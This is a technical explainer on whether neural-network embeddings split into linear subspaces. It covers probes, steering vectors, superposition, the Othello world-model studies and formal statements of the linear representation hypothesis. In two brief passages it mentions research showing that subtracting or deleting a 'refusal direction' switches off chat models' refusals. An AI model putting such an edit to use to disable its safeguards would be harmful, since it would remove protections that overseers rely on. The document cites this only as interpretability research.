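# Splitting learned embeddings into linear subspaces: how it is done, how it is tested, and when the assumption fails

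## What it means to split an embedding into subspaces

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, such as a sentence or a picture, at some point on the way to its output. Other names for it are representation and activation. The list may hold a few hundred numbers in a small language model and tens of thousands in a large one, and it carries information about many facets of the input at once. A *facet* (also called a concept, feature or factor) is an aspect of the input that can vary, such as what a text is about, how formal it is, which language it is in, or whether the subject of the sentence is plural.

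Researchers often assume that an embedding is a sum of parts, each of which lies in its own linear subspace and carries one facet of the text. This is the *decomposability assumption*. If it holds, simple linear algebra is enough to compare two texts by topic alone, or to change a text's tone without changing its topic. The assumption belongs to a broader family of claims known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using that phrase in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. A substantial fraction of that literature assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method.

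Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer transforms the vectors it receives using learned matrices and a nonlinear function, then adds the results to those vectors. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore its starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. Because the vector depends on both the layer and the token, "the embedding of this text" is incomplete unless both are specified. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for instance, uses the vector at the last token, a little under halfway up the stack.

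This additive design is one reason to expect subspaces. An attention head, the component that moves information from one token to another, often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can add their results to separate subspaces of the stream without interfering. A head's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates of the stream are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's outputs identical. Anyone trying to find tone therefore has to look for a direction or a subspace rather than a single coordinate.

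### Directions, subspaces and projections

An embedding x is a list of d numbers, which we can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d. The length of x, written ‖x‖, is √(x·x). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the *cosine* of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles (*orthogonal*) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

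A *direction* is a vector u of length 1, and x·u measures how far x extends along it. The *variance* along u is the average squared distance of x·u from its mean over a collection of inputs. Some facets account for far more variance than others, and the facets with little variance are hard to measure when the directions are not orthogonal.

The angle between two embeddings depends on the choice of inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number, though people seldom mention this choice. The ordinary dot product is the default, but Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, points out that it is not at all clear which inner product suits the spaces inside a language model. If someone stretches the space along one axis and undoes the stretch in the weights that come next, the model's outputs stay the same, but the angles between its embeddings change.

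A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of one or more directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, two independent directions give a plane, and so on. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other.

*Projection* extracts the part of a vector that belongs to a subspace. The *orthogonal projection* of x is the point of the subspace closest to x. For a line along a unit vector u, it is (x·u)u, and for a larger subspace it is the sum of such terms over a set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace. An *oblique projection* instead moves x into the subspace along some other chosen set of directions. Similarly, the shadow of the top of a pole falls at the pole's foot when the sun is directly overhead, but elsewhere on the ground when the sun is lower. An oblique projection requires choosing the directions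 to move along, which in practice are the directions of whatever one wants to ignore.

A *linear probe* is a classifier or regression that predicts a facet from an embedding x using a single dot product. For example, training a probe for grammatical number finds a vector w and a threshold c such that w·x > c for plural subjects and w·x < c for singular ones.

### From word analogies to subspaces

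The idea came from word vectors. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported that in vectors learned from plain text, king − man + woman is close to queen. If so, the step from man to woman is about the same as the step from king to queen, the four words roughly form a parallelogram, and one can add a gender direction to a word's vector. Analogy questions became the standard test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

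*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reported 75% accuracy on this test for its 300-dimensional word vectors. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger and more balanced test called BATS, with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each, and 99,200 questions. GloVe vectors averaged 28.5% on it. GloVe vectors that Gladkova and her colleagues trained with the original settings scored 80.4% on the older test, so poor training was not the cause. The older test drew heavily from a few easy relations, with more than half of its semantic questions about countries and their capitals. On BATS, a second, simpler model got up to 79% of the capital questions right, but 0% of those that pair an animal with its shelter (such as fox and den).

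The scoring also inflated the results. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) recounts that b − a + c often lies closest to one of the three input words, and in those cases the expected answer ranks first only because the test excludes those words. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) instead measured how parallel the offsets of related pairs are, without using analogy questions. Averages for groups of BATS relations ranged from 0.54 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Word vectors do therefore contain such regularities, though they are strong for some relations and barely detectable for others.

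Later work on a full language model suggests that using the whole vector was part of the problem. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the old analogies on the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b and got 47% accuracy. When they passed the vectors through the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, accuracy rose to 80%. A different set of heads, which copy the literal word, worked better for spelling relations such as "code" and "coding". Reducing the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not hurt accuracy. Meaning and spelling seem to occupy different, fairly small parts of the same vector, and each adds noise to arithmetic meant for the other.

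### The assumption and its three versions

Written out, the decomposability assumption is

x = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k + r,

where each part xᵢ lies in a subspace Vᵢ and r is a remainder. On its own the equation is empty, because anyone can cut any vector into pieces like this in endless ways. The content lies in a further demand: x₁ must depend on the first facet and on nothing else, x₂ on the second, and so on. When a text goes from casual to formal, its tone part moves and its topic part stays where it was.

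*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) breaks this into two properties, decomposability and linearity. Decomposability, in the paper's narrower sense, means that an embedding can be described by features whose meanings don't depend on the values of the other features. Linearity means that each feature has a fixed direction and that the embedding is the sum of each feature's value times its direction. Only the step from feature values to embedding has to be linear. For example, whether a text is about law is a very nonlinear function of its letters, and the network may need many layers to compute it.

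The equation also doesn't guarantee that the remainder is free of the facets. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found subspaces in the language model BERT that held nearly all the readable information about gender or profession, but much of the same information also remained outside them.

The assumption comes in three versions, which differ in how the subspaces lie to one another.

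With **orthogonal subspaces**, every Vᵢ is at right angles to every other. An orthogonal projection then recovers each part exactly, and (if the remainder is orthogonal to the rest as well) the dot product of two embeddings is the sum of the dot products of their parts, so overall similarity can be split by facet. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generated together, with each token standing for one combination of the five outputs. Tracking the joint state of five independent three-state processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance, with a separate orthogonal subspace for each process. Larger networks, with ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar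 results. The researchers designed this data to split into separate parts, and ordinary text may not split this way.

**Overlapping subspaces.** The subspaces may instead meet at angles other than 90 degrees. The split is still unique if no nonzero vector in one subspace is a weighted sum of vectors from the others, and oblique projections recover it. If two subspaces share a direction, the split is not unique, because the component along that direction could belong to either facet. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compared the twenty leading axes for sentiment, for expressions of depression and for political leaning in five language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between sentiment and depression was 0.318, which means that deleting the axes of one removes about 32% of the squared length of the other's axes. The overlap between sentiment and political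 leaning was 0.096. In all five models, sentiment and depression overlapped more with each other than either did with political leaning, as one might expect, since texts that express depression are mostly negative.

**Superposition** is the storing of more features than a space has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has at most d orthogonal directions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. Unlike with mere overlap, no fixed set of linear readers can recover all the features exactly for every combination of values. Superposition can still work if only a few features are active on any one input, because they then seldom interfere with each other. It also helps that the number of *almost* orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with d.

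The standard illustration is a toy network in which Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates the errors this arrangement causes. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, so if two neighbouring features are both present with value 1, reading one of them by a dot product returns 1.31 instead of 1, which is a tolerable error. But if all five are present with value 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

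### Reading a facet and changing it

Four invented texts are enough to show what goes wrong when subspaces overlap. Each is about law (s = +1) or sport (s = −1), and each is formal (t = +1) or casual (t = −1). The network embeds them in two dimensions as

x = 3s·a + t·b,

where a is the topic direction, b is the tone direction, and topic counts three times as much as tone.

Suppose first that a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The formal law text is at (3, 1) and the casual sport text is at (−3, −1). The first coordinate gives the topic and the second gives the tone. Topic accounts for 9 of the 10 units of variance, but this does not make the tone any harder to recover.

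If the tone direction is instead b = (1/2, √3/2), which still has length 1 but lies at 60° to a, the dot product with b no longer isolates tone. Because a·b is now 1/2, x·b = 1.5s + t, and the topic term outweighs the tone term.

| Text | s | t | x | Dot product with b | Dot product with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, formal | +1 | +1 | (3.5, 0.87) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Law, casual | +1 | −1 | (2.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 |
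| Sport, formal | −1 | +1 | (−2.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sport, casual | −1 | −1 | (−3.5, −0.87) | −2.5 | −1 |

The casual law text comes out as formal and the formal sport text as casual, so two of the four readings are wrong. Topic accounts for 2.25 of the 3.25 units of variance along b. Overlap mostly distorts readings of the weaker facet, which here is formality. Formality also affects the topic reading, taken by the dot product with a, but the error is only ±0.5 against a signal of ±3, so the sign is always right.

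The last column corrects this by using the reading vector w = (0, 2/√3). It is the only vector with w·a = 0, so that topic cannot affect the reading, and w·b = 1, so that tone keeps its true size. Then w·x = t exactly. Fitting a linear probe to the tone labels of these four texts by least squares gives the same w. The vector (x·b)b is the orthogonal projection of x onto the tone line, and (w·x)b is the oblique projection of x onto that line along a.

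We can use w to read tone, but we need b to change it. Adding 2b to the casual law text moves it from (2.5, −0.87) to (3.5, 0.87), the position of the formal law text. If we instead add 1.5w, just enough for the tone to read +1, the text lands at (2.5, 0.87), which equals 2a + b. Its tone is right, but its topic part has shrunk from 3 to 2, so the text is now less about law. The vectors w and b are 30° apart, and neither is a good substitute for the other.

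*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction from which a concept is easiest to read the *filter*, and the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes the *pattern*. Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014 and showed that multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data (the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together) gives a vector proportional to the pattern. The covariance matrix of the four texts is 9aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Since w·a = 0 and w·b = 1, multiplying it by the filter w gives the pattern b. Filter and pattern coincide when the facets are orthogonal, as with the untilted b. Replacing the dot product with an inner product that makes a and b orthogonal also makes them coincide, and formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis take this approach.

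In real models the gap can be large. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions in three language models, running from a filter, adjusted for covariance, to the pattern, which is the difference between the average embeddings of two classes. They scored each direction for reading by how often it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. They also scored it for *steering*, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding the direction to the embedding. For a fair comparison, they fixed how much each push could disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best directions for reading ranked 96–98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60–89% for the difference of averages. For steering, the order reversed for truthfulness, where the best direction for reading shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of averages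 did. The best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

How much this matters depends on the facet. For sentiment, the direction that best predicted it steered about as well as the difference of averages did. Levine describes a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that, in several chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request and also turns refusal on when added or off when subtracted.

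## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "The model represents tone linearly" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify whether "represents" refers to reading tone or steering it, and the answer can depend on which is meant, since the directions that Sadeghi and Becker found best for reading truthfulness were poor for steering it. It also doesn't specify which layer and which texts it covers, who decides what counts as formal, or how many errors are too many. Someone who wants the claim to be true can therefore usually find a setting in which it is.

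### The strong and the weak version

A common wording, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, is that networks represent features of the input as directions in embedding space. Smith (2024) points out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that this could mean two things. In the strong version, all or the vast majority of the features a network uses are directions, while in the weak version, some or many are.

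A clear exception refutes the strong claim that *all* features are directions, and researchers have found several. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Finding linear features is much weaker evidence for the strong claim, since people who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features. Smith first argued only that the strong claim was probably untrue, but wrote in a later review of the post that a title calling it simply wrong would have been better.

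The weak version has the opposite problem in that nothing can refute it. Lee and colleagues observe that if a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can always reply that it wasn't one of the "some". Showing that one feature is linear also doesn't show that another is, even if they have the same name. One study of gender turns "king" into "queen", while another looks at gender bias in sentences about a nurse, and a result for one is little evidence about the other. Results may not carry over to new models either, because those models have new embedding spaces. So the weak version is almost certainly true, but it gives no reason to expect that tone is linear in any particular model.

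### Three senses of "linear"

Even for one feature, "linear" has several meanings. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three, which for tone would be:

- *Subspace:* whenever two texts differ only in tone, the difference between their embeddings lies along the same line.
- *Measurement:* a linear probe can read the tone.
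- *Intervention:* adding a fixed vector changes the tone and leaves everything else alone.

Park and colleagues prove that these are connected at the last layer of a language model. There the model has computed a vector λ from the text so far, and it holds a vector γ for every possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so when we compare two words the constant of proportionality cancels:

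log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ_queen − γ_king).

Suppose the differences queen − king, woman − man, and those for all similar pairs point in one direction g. Then the log-odds for every such pair are a positive multiple of λ·g, so g is a linear probe for gender. The subspace sense, applied to the word vectors, therefore implies the measurement sense.

To intervene, we add a different vector ℓ to λ. This vector must satisfy ℓ·g > 0, so that the female word becomes more likely. For every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French, ℓ must also have a dot product of zero with the direction corresponding to g, so that the odds for that concept do not change. In the four texts about law and sport, the reading vector w corresponds to g and the tone direction b corresponds to ℓ. Park and colleagues construct a "causal inner product" under which the two kinds of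 vector coincide.

The proof covers only the last layer, because it relies on the formula that turns λ into word probabilities. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. The proof also requires concepts with natural opposites, which "is about an animal" lacks. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without opposites.

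Without these assumptions, an embedding can satisfy one sense of the claim but not another. For example, in the version of the four texts where topic and tone are at right angles, we can move only the formal sport text, from (−3, 1) to (−5, 1). The second coordinate still gives the tone exactly and the sign of the first still gives the topic, so linear probes work perfectly for both. But the step from casual to formal is now (0, 2) for law and (−2, 2) for sport. These steps are 45° apart, so no single tone direction exists, and the embedding is no longer a topic part plus a tone part. *Beyond Decodability* reports a similar result in practice for vision models trained from scratch, which often have features that a linear probe can read even though their embeddings are not sums of parts.

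The reverse can also happen. In the toy network's pentagon, the five features add up, but a linear function cannot always recover them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation (features add up in the embedding) from linear accessibility (a linear function can recover them).

### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the original wording ran together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Olah thinks the linear behaviour matters much more, and describes it with two requirements. *Composition as addition* means that when several features are present, the embedding is the sum of their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. (Olah considers a third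 requirement, that a linear function can recover the intensity up to some noise, but is not confident that it belongs in the definition.)

On this view a circle of weekdays need not be an exception. Each point on the circle could be the end of a ray, with the length along the ray giving the intensity, and the circular feature could still add to other features. Olah expects most interpretability work to need little change if features are multidimensional, but says a failure of addition or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Whether the weekdays refute the strong version therefore depends on which of the two claims it makes.

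The altered sport text violates addition. The four texts cannot test scaling, because tone takes only two values and any two points lie on a line. A test would need a text with, say, t = 2, which should land at 3s·a + 2b if scaling holds. Much of the evidence for linear features comes from two-way contrasts like this one, so it cannot test scaling either.

### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should specify a model M, a location in it (a layer and a token position), a feature, a collection of inputs D, a loss and a tolerance ε. The feature labels each input x with a value y(x), and the loss scores errors. A researcher must then say which of two claims they are making.

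**Formation** is the claim that the feature can be read. It holds if there are weights W and an offset c such that

average over D of loss(W·emb(x) + c, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where emb(x) is the embedding at the chosen location. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the left side is simply the probe's error rate.

**Use** is the claim that the model relies on the information the probe decodes. It holds if a specified change to the embedding produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

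For the four texts with the tilted tone direction, the claim might read as follows:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model and location | The invented network, at the last token of its middle layer |
| Feature | Tone, labelled +1 for formal and −1 for casual |
| Data | The four texts, each equally often |
| Loss and tolerance | Share of texts with the wrong label, at most 5% |
| Formation | Some linear probe labels tone within this tolerance |
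| Use | After we add 2b to a casual text's embedding, the network continues it as it would the formal text on the same topic |

The formation claim is true because w gets all four labels right. The claim requires only that at least one probe succeed, so b's two errors don't matter. The use claim is undecided because the example doesn't define what later layers do with these vectors.

Whether the formation claim holds can depend on the choice of data. If the network ignored tone completely, so that x = 3s·a, every linear probe for tone would get half the labels wrong on the four texts. But if the data contained only formal law texts and casual sport texts, a probe could use the topic to get every tone label right, and the formation claim would hold for a network that does not represent tone.

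Formation is also weaker than the decomposability assumption. If we move the formal sport text to (−5, 1), the formation claims for topic and for tone both hold, but the embedding doesn't split into a sum of a topic part and a tone part. Relying on the split therefore requires a separate test that the tone part stays the same across topics.

### How the choice of feature decides the answer

A good illustration comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid and capture each other's pieces by flipping them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, only to predict legal next moves. The training data included no description of the board, but nonlinear probes could recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the transformer's embeddings. Linear probes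 did poorly, which suggested that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common state of each square at each move) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
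| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The reason is that a linear probe can add two variables but can't multiply them, while a nonlinear probe can do both. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then m·p, with +1 for black. Even the 75% accuracy probably reflects little information about colour. On average a little over half the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network and got nearly the same results, with about 75% for black and white and up to 99.5% for mine and yours.

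Any claim that a feature is represented linearly can be rescued trivially by relabelling, because a feature defined as the output of a given linear probe is linear by construction. Nanda and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

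A new labelling is credible if it predicts something beyond the probe's own accuracy. The labels "mine" and "yours" met this test, because adding the corresponding directions to the embeddings changed which moves the network treated as legal, and the changes matched the altered board.

The Othello networks also show why Lee and colleagues separate formation from use. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board with a linear probe even from a single-layer network, but editing what they read did not have the expected effect on the network's moves. In their eight-layer network, edits worked mostly in the middle layers and failed in the last two, where the probe was close to its most accurate. So the formation claim can hold for a feature at a layer where the use claim fails.

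### Assuming the hypothesis to justify a method

Few papers state their claim this carefully. Lee and colleagues list 38 papers that invoke the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as a probe or a steering vector. They also list 11 that report supporting examples, only two of which are among the 38, and 6 that report counterexamples.

If the hypothesis fails for the model and feature that such a paper studies, its results still hold, so a steering vector that changed the model's output as intended still did so. But the reason for using a linear method is gone, and unless the researchers also tried a nonlinear one, nobody knows whether it would have done better. The work cited to support the hypothesis also often covers a different case. A theorem about the last layer doesn't justify a probe in a middle layer, and a result about gender doesn't justify a probe for tone.

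### Which representations count as the same

Lee and colleagues' definition does not state which changes to the embeddings merely redescribe the same computation. This matters because two networks can compute the same function with different internal numbers, and a claim about what a network computes should not depend on which numbers training produced. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is therefore a family of claims that differ in which changes they count as redescription. The *group* in the title is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and its *action* is what those transformations do to the embeddings.

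Let A be the matrix that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1/2, √3/2). It turns the version of the four texts with topic and tone at right angles into the version with the two directions at 60°. If the next layer undoes A, both versions give the same outputs, even though "tone is orthogonal to topic" is true only of the first.

| Claim | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, shift | Rotation or reflection, shift |
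|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read tone | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The casual-to-formal step is the same for both topics | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Tone is at right angles to topic | Can fail | Survives | Survives |
| The casual-to-formal step has length 2 | Can fail | Can fail | Survives |

Formation claims thus don't depend on the choice of geometry, at least if the probe's training doesn't penalise large weights, but claims about angles and lengths do. The same argument explains why reading and steering vectors differ. Under the map A, a step v between embeddings becomes Av, while a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. In the version with right angles, both vectors for tone are (0, 1). After the map, the step is (1/2, √3/2) and the probe is (0, 2/√3), which are the b and w of the tilted version.

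Researchers often switch between such claims without noticing. Yao and colleagues give the example of the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues, who induce refusal by adding a vector whose length matters. To remove refusal, they delete the component along the vector's line, and the vector's length makes no difference. Both interventions work, but they support different claims, and reporting them together as evidence for "a single direction" hides the difference.

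The architecture also limits the choice. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In the basic design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. The head's computation therefore doesn't determine the angles between its keys. KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, could discard different tokens in two networks that otherwise behave identically.

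Yao and colleagues agree that the angles and lengths in a trained network are facts about that particular set of weights. They argue that anyone who wants to claim more has to show that the angles and lengths stay stable across training runs.

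## Deciding whether a clean split is likely

Testing a claim about tone takes labelled texts and a lot of work, so it helps to estimate beforehand whether the claim will hold. Several theories give reasons why training would put different facets into different subspaces. Each depends on assumptions about the data, the training method or the layer, which anyone planning a split can check against their own case.

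### Data that comes in parts

Suppose that texts differ only in topic and tone, and that the first few words of a text leave a 70% chance that it is about law and a 60% chance that it is formal. A model that predicts the next word could represent this in two ways. A *joint* representation holds a probability for each of the four combinations. These probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A *factored* representation holds only the two numbers, 70% and 60%, each in its own subspace. If topic and tone are independent, this loses no information, because the chance of a formal law text is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the other three chances can be calculated the same way. The difference in dimensions grows quickly with the number of parts. For the five hidden processes of Shai and colleagues, a joint representation needs 242 dimensions and a factored one needs 10.

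The factored version stays lossless only if the facets remain independent as the model reads more tokens. Each new token changes the probability of each combination of topic and tone according to how likely that combination was to produce it. If that likelihood is always the product of a number that depends only on topic and a number that depends only on tone, a table of probabilities that starts as a product remains one. Shai and colleagues call this condition *conditional independence* and prove the general result. One process can influence another, as long as their hidden states evolve separately given the emitted token.

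Noise is enough to break the condition. In an example with four tokens, one for each combination of topic and tone, a token drawn at random replaces the correct one 40% of the time. A reader who starts out considering all four combinations equally likely and sees the formal-law token should give formal law 70% and each other combination 10%. Law and formality then each have a probability of 80%. If they were independent, formal law would have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, rather than 70%, so the facets are linked in a way that a factored representation cannot store. If the text turns out to be casual, the token must have been noise and is no evidence for law.

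To test which representation transformers learn, Shai and colleagues combined the symbols from all five processes into a single, arbitrarily numbered token, so that the token numbers didn't reveal the parts. Three of the processes emit one of three symbols and two emit one of four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. A start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The networks were small four-layer versions of GPT-2, trained only to predict the next token. Before training, 95% of the variance in the residual stream took up about 100 dimensions, and after training about 11. At the same threshold, the theory predicts 10 dimensions for the factored representation and 135 for the joint one. The figure of 135 is a fairer comparison than 242 because many of the joint dimensions carry little variance. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so the similar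 results from networks with 480 dimensions are stronger evidence that training favours factoring.

To test orthogonality, the researchers varied the output of one process while holding the other four fixed, and took the main directions in which the embedding moved as that process's subspace. After training, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14 and their combined span had 12, so they shared few directions. This doesn't show that the subspaces were at right angles, since two lines at 60° also span a plane. A direct measure of overlap gives better evidence. It fell for all ten pairs of processes, though only in the first two dimensions of each subspace. The split was already visible in the starting vectors that the network looks up for each token, before any layer had acted on them.

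The results also held under some kinds of dependence. When each process depended on the outputs of those before it but conditional independence was preserved, the networks still learned factored representations. When a noisy channel replaced some tokens at random, the factored representation lost information, yet at every noise level the networks first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and recovered the lost information. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, two older kinds of network that read one token at a time, showed a similar but less clear pattern.

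Ordinary text is a harder case because topic and tone are correlated before the model processes any of it. Legal writing, for example, is formal more often than sports writing is. Shai and colleagues note that slight correlations at the start fade as the processes evolve. But a text's topic and tone mostly stay fixed, and when they do, the correlation lasts until the text has made at least one of them clear. The experiments therefore support a split most strongly for facets that vary independently in the training data, whether or not people have names for them.

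### Recognising new combinations

A different argument starts from what a model can do. No training set contains every combination of facets, and yet people expect a classifier that recognises cats and recognises snow to cope with a cat in snow. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what the embeddings must look like if linear probes are to achieve this. They set three requirements:

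- *Divisibility:* the space has a region for every combination of values, so that the probes can in principle label all of them.
- *Transferability:* probes trained on any permitted subset of the combinations label all the rest correctly.
- *Stability:* probes trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

For facets with two values each, they prove that embeddings meeting all three must be sums of one vector per facet, and that the step between one facet's two values must be at right angles to the step for every other facet. The converse also holds. The proof assumes probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the standard loss for classifiers. When many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, this training gradually approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

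The four texts about law and sport show why the angle matters. With two facets, each training set the proof permits contains three of the four texts. In the version with topic and tone at right angles, the texts form a rectangle. Whichever text we leave out, the widest gap between the formal and casual texts is the same horizontal band, and the omitted text falls on the correct side of it.

In the version with the directions at 60°, if the formal sport text is left out of training, the closest formal and casual texts are the two about law, so the boundary runs halfway between them, at x·b = 1.5. The formal sport text has x·b = −0.5, so the probe classifies it as casual. If the casual law text is left out instead, the probe classifies it as formal. Leaving out either of the other two texts causes no mistake, so the probe transfers from two of the four training sets.

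The tilted embedding is still an exact sum of a topic part and a tone part, and a least-squares probe with an intercept, fitted to the same three texts, recovers w and labels the fourth correctly. In this example, generalisation requires additive parts whatever the probe, but whether it also requires right angles depends on how the probe learns. Someone who can choose the probe therefore has less reason to insist on orthogonal subspaces.

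The theorem also requires success from every permitted training set, with identical probabilities each time. Real models only approximate this, and Uselis and colleagues measured how closely. They used pretrained image models from three families: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images varied systematically in properties such as shape, size, colour and position. To estimate the vector for "red", they averaged the embeddings of all red images, and they did the same for every other value. They then measured how well sums of these vectors accounted for the variation in the embeddings. For this measurement, they discarded directions that the probes don't use and rescaled the rest so that a few large ones could not dominate.

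The sums explained 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The average cosine was about 0.54 between steps for the same facet and about 0.1 between steps for different facets. In an untrained network, steps for different facets averaged 0.32, so training had moved them towards right angles. Values of the same facet, such as red and blue, exclude each other, and under the theorem they can lie at any angle.

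Models with a more additive structure also generalised better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Across dozens of models, accuracy rose with the share of variation that the sums explained. The models differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't show that additivity causes the generalisation. But it does mean that a clean split between two facets is less likely if a model often fails on unusual combinations of them.

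### Room for many features

Neither argument accounts for superposition, although a language model has to represent far more than topic and tone. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions d a network needs to store m features by addition when at most k are active on any input.

| How later computation reads the features | Dimensions needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| By any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
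| By linear probes | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The number of dimensions, d, grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, for both linear and nonlinear reading. Doubling k, the number of features active at once, roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need, but only about doubles the number that suffices for nonlinear reading.

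The k² comes from adding up the interference between active features. Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, and each reading may be off by at most ε. If k active features each disturb a reading by less than ε/k, the total error stays below ε. Random directions have dot products below ε/k once d reaches about 4(k/ε)² ln m. For a million features, ten active at a time, and a tolerance of 0.5, this gives about 22,000 dimensions, over five times the width of Llama-2-7b. This figure assumes the worst case, in which all the disturbances have the same sign, so a network that tolerates occasional errors can use far fewer dimensions.

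These bounds concern what is possible, and ample room for features doesn't guarantee orthogonal subspaces. Like the reading vector w for tone, a linear probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, which need not be orthogonal to one another. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the feature directions are almost parallel and linear probes still work, though it requires longer vectors.

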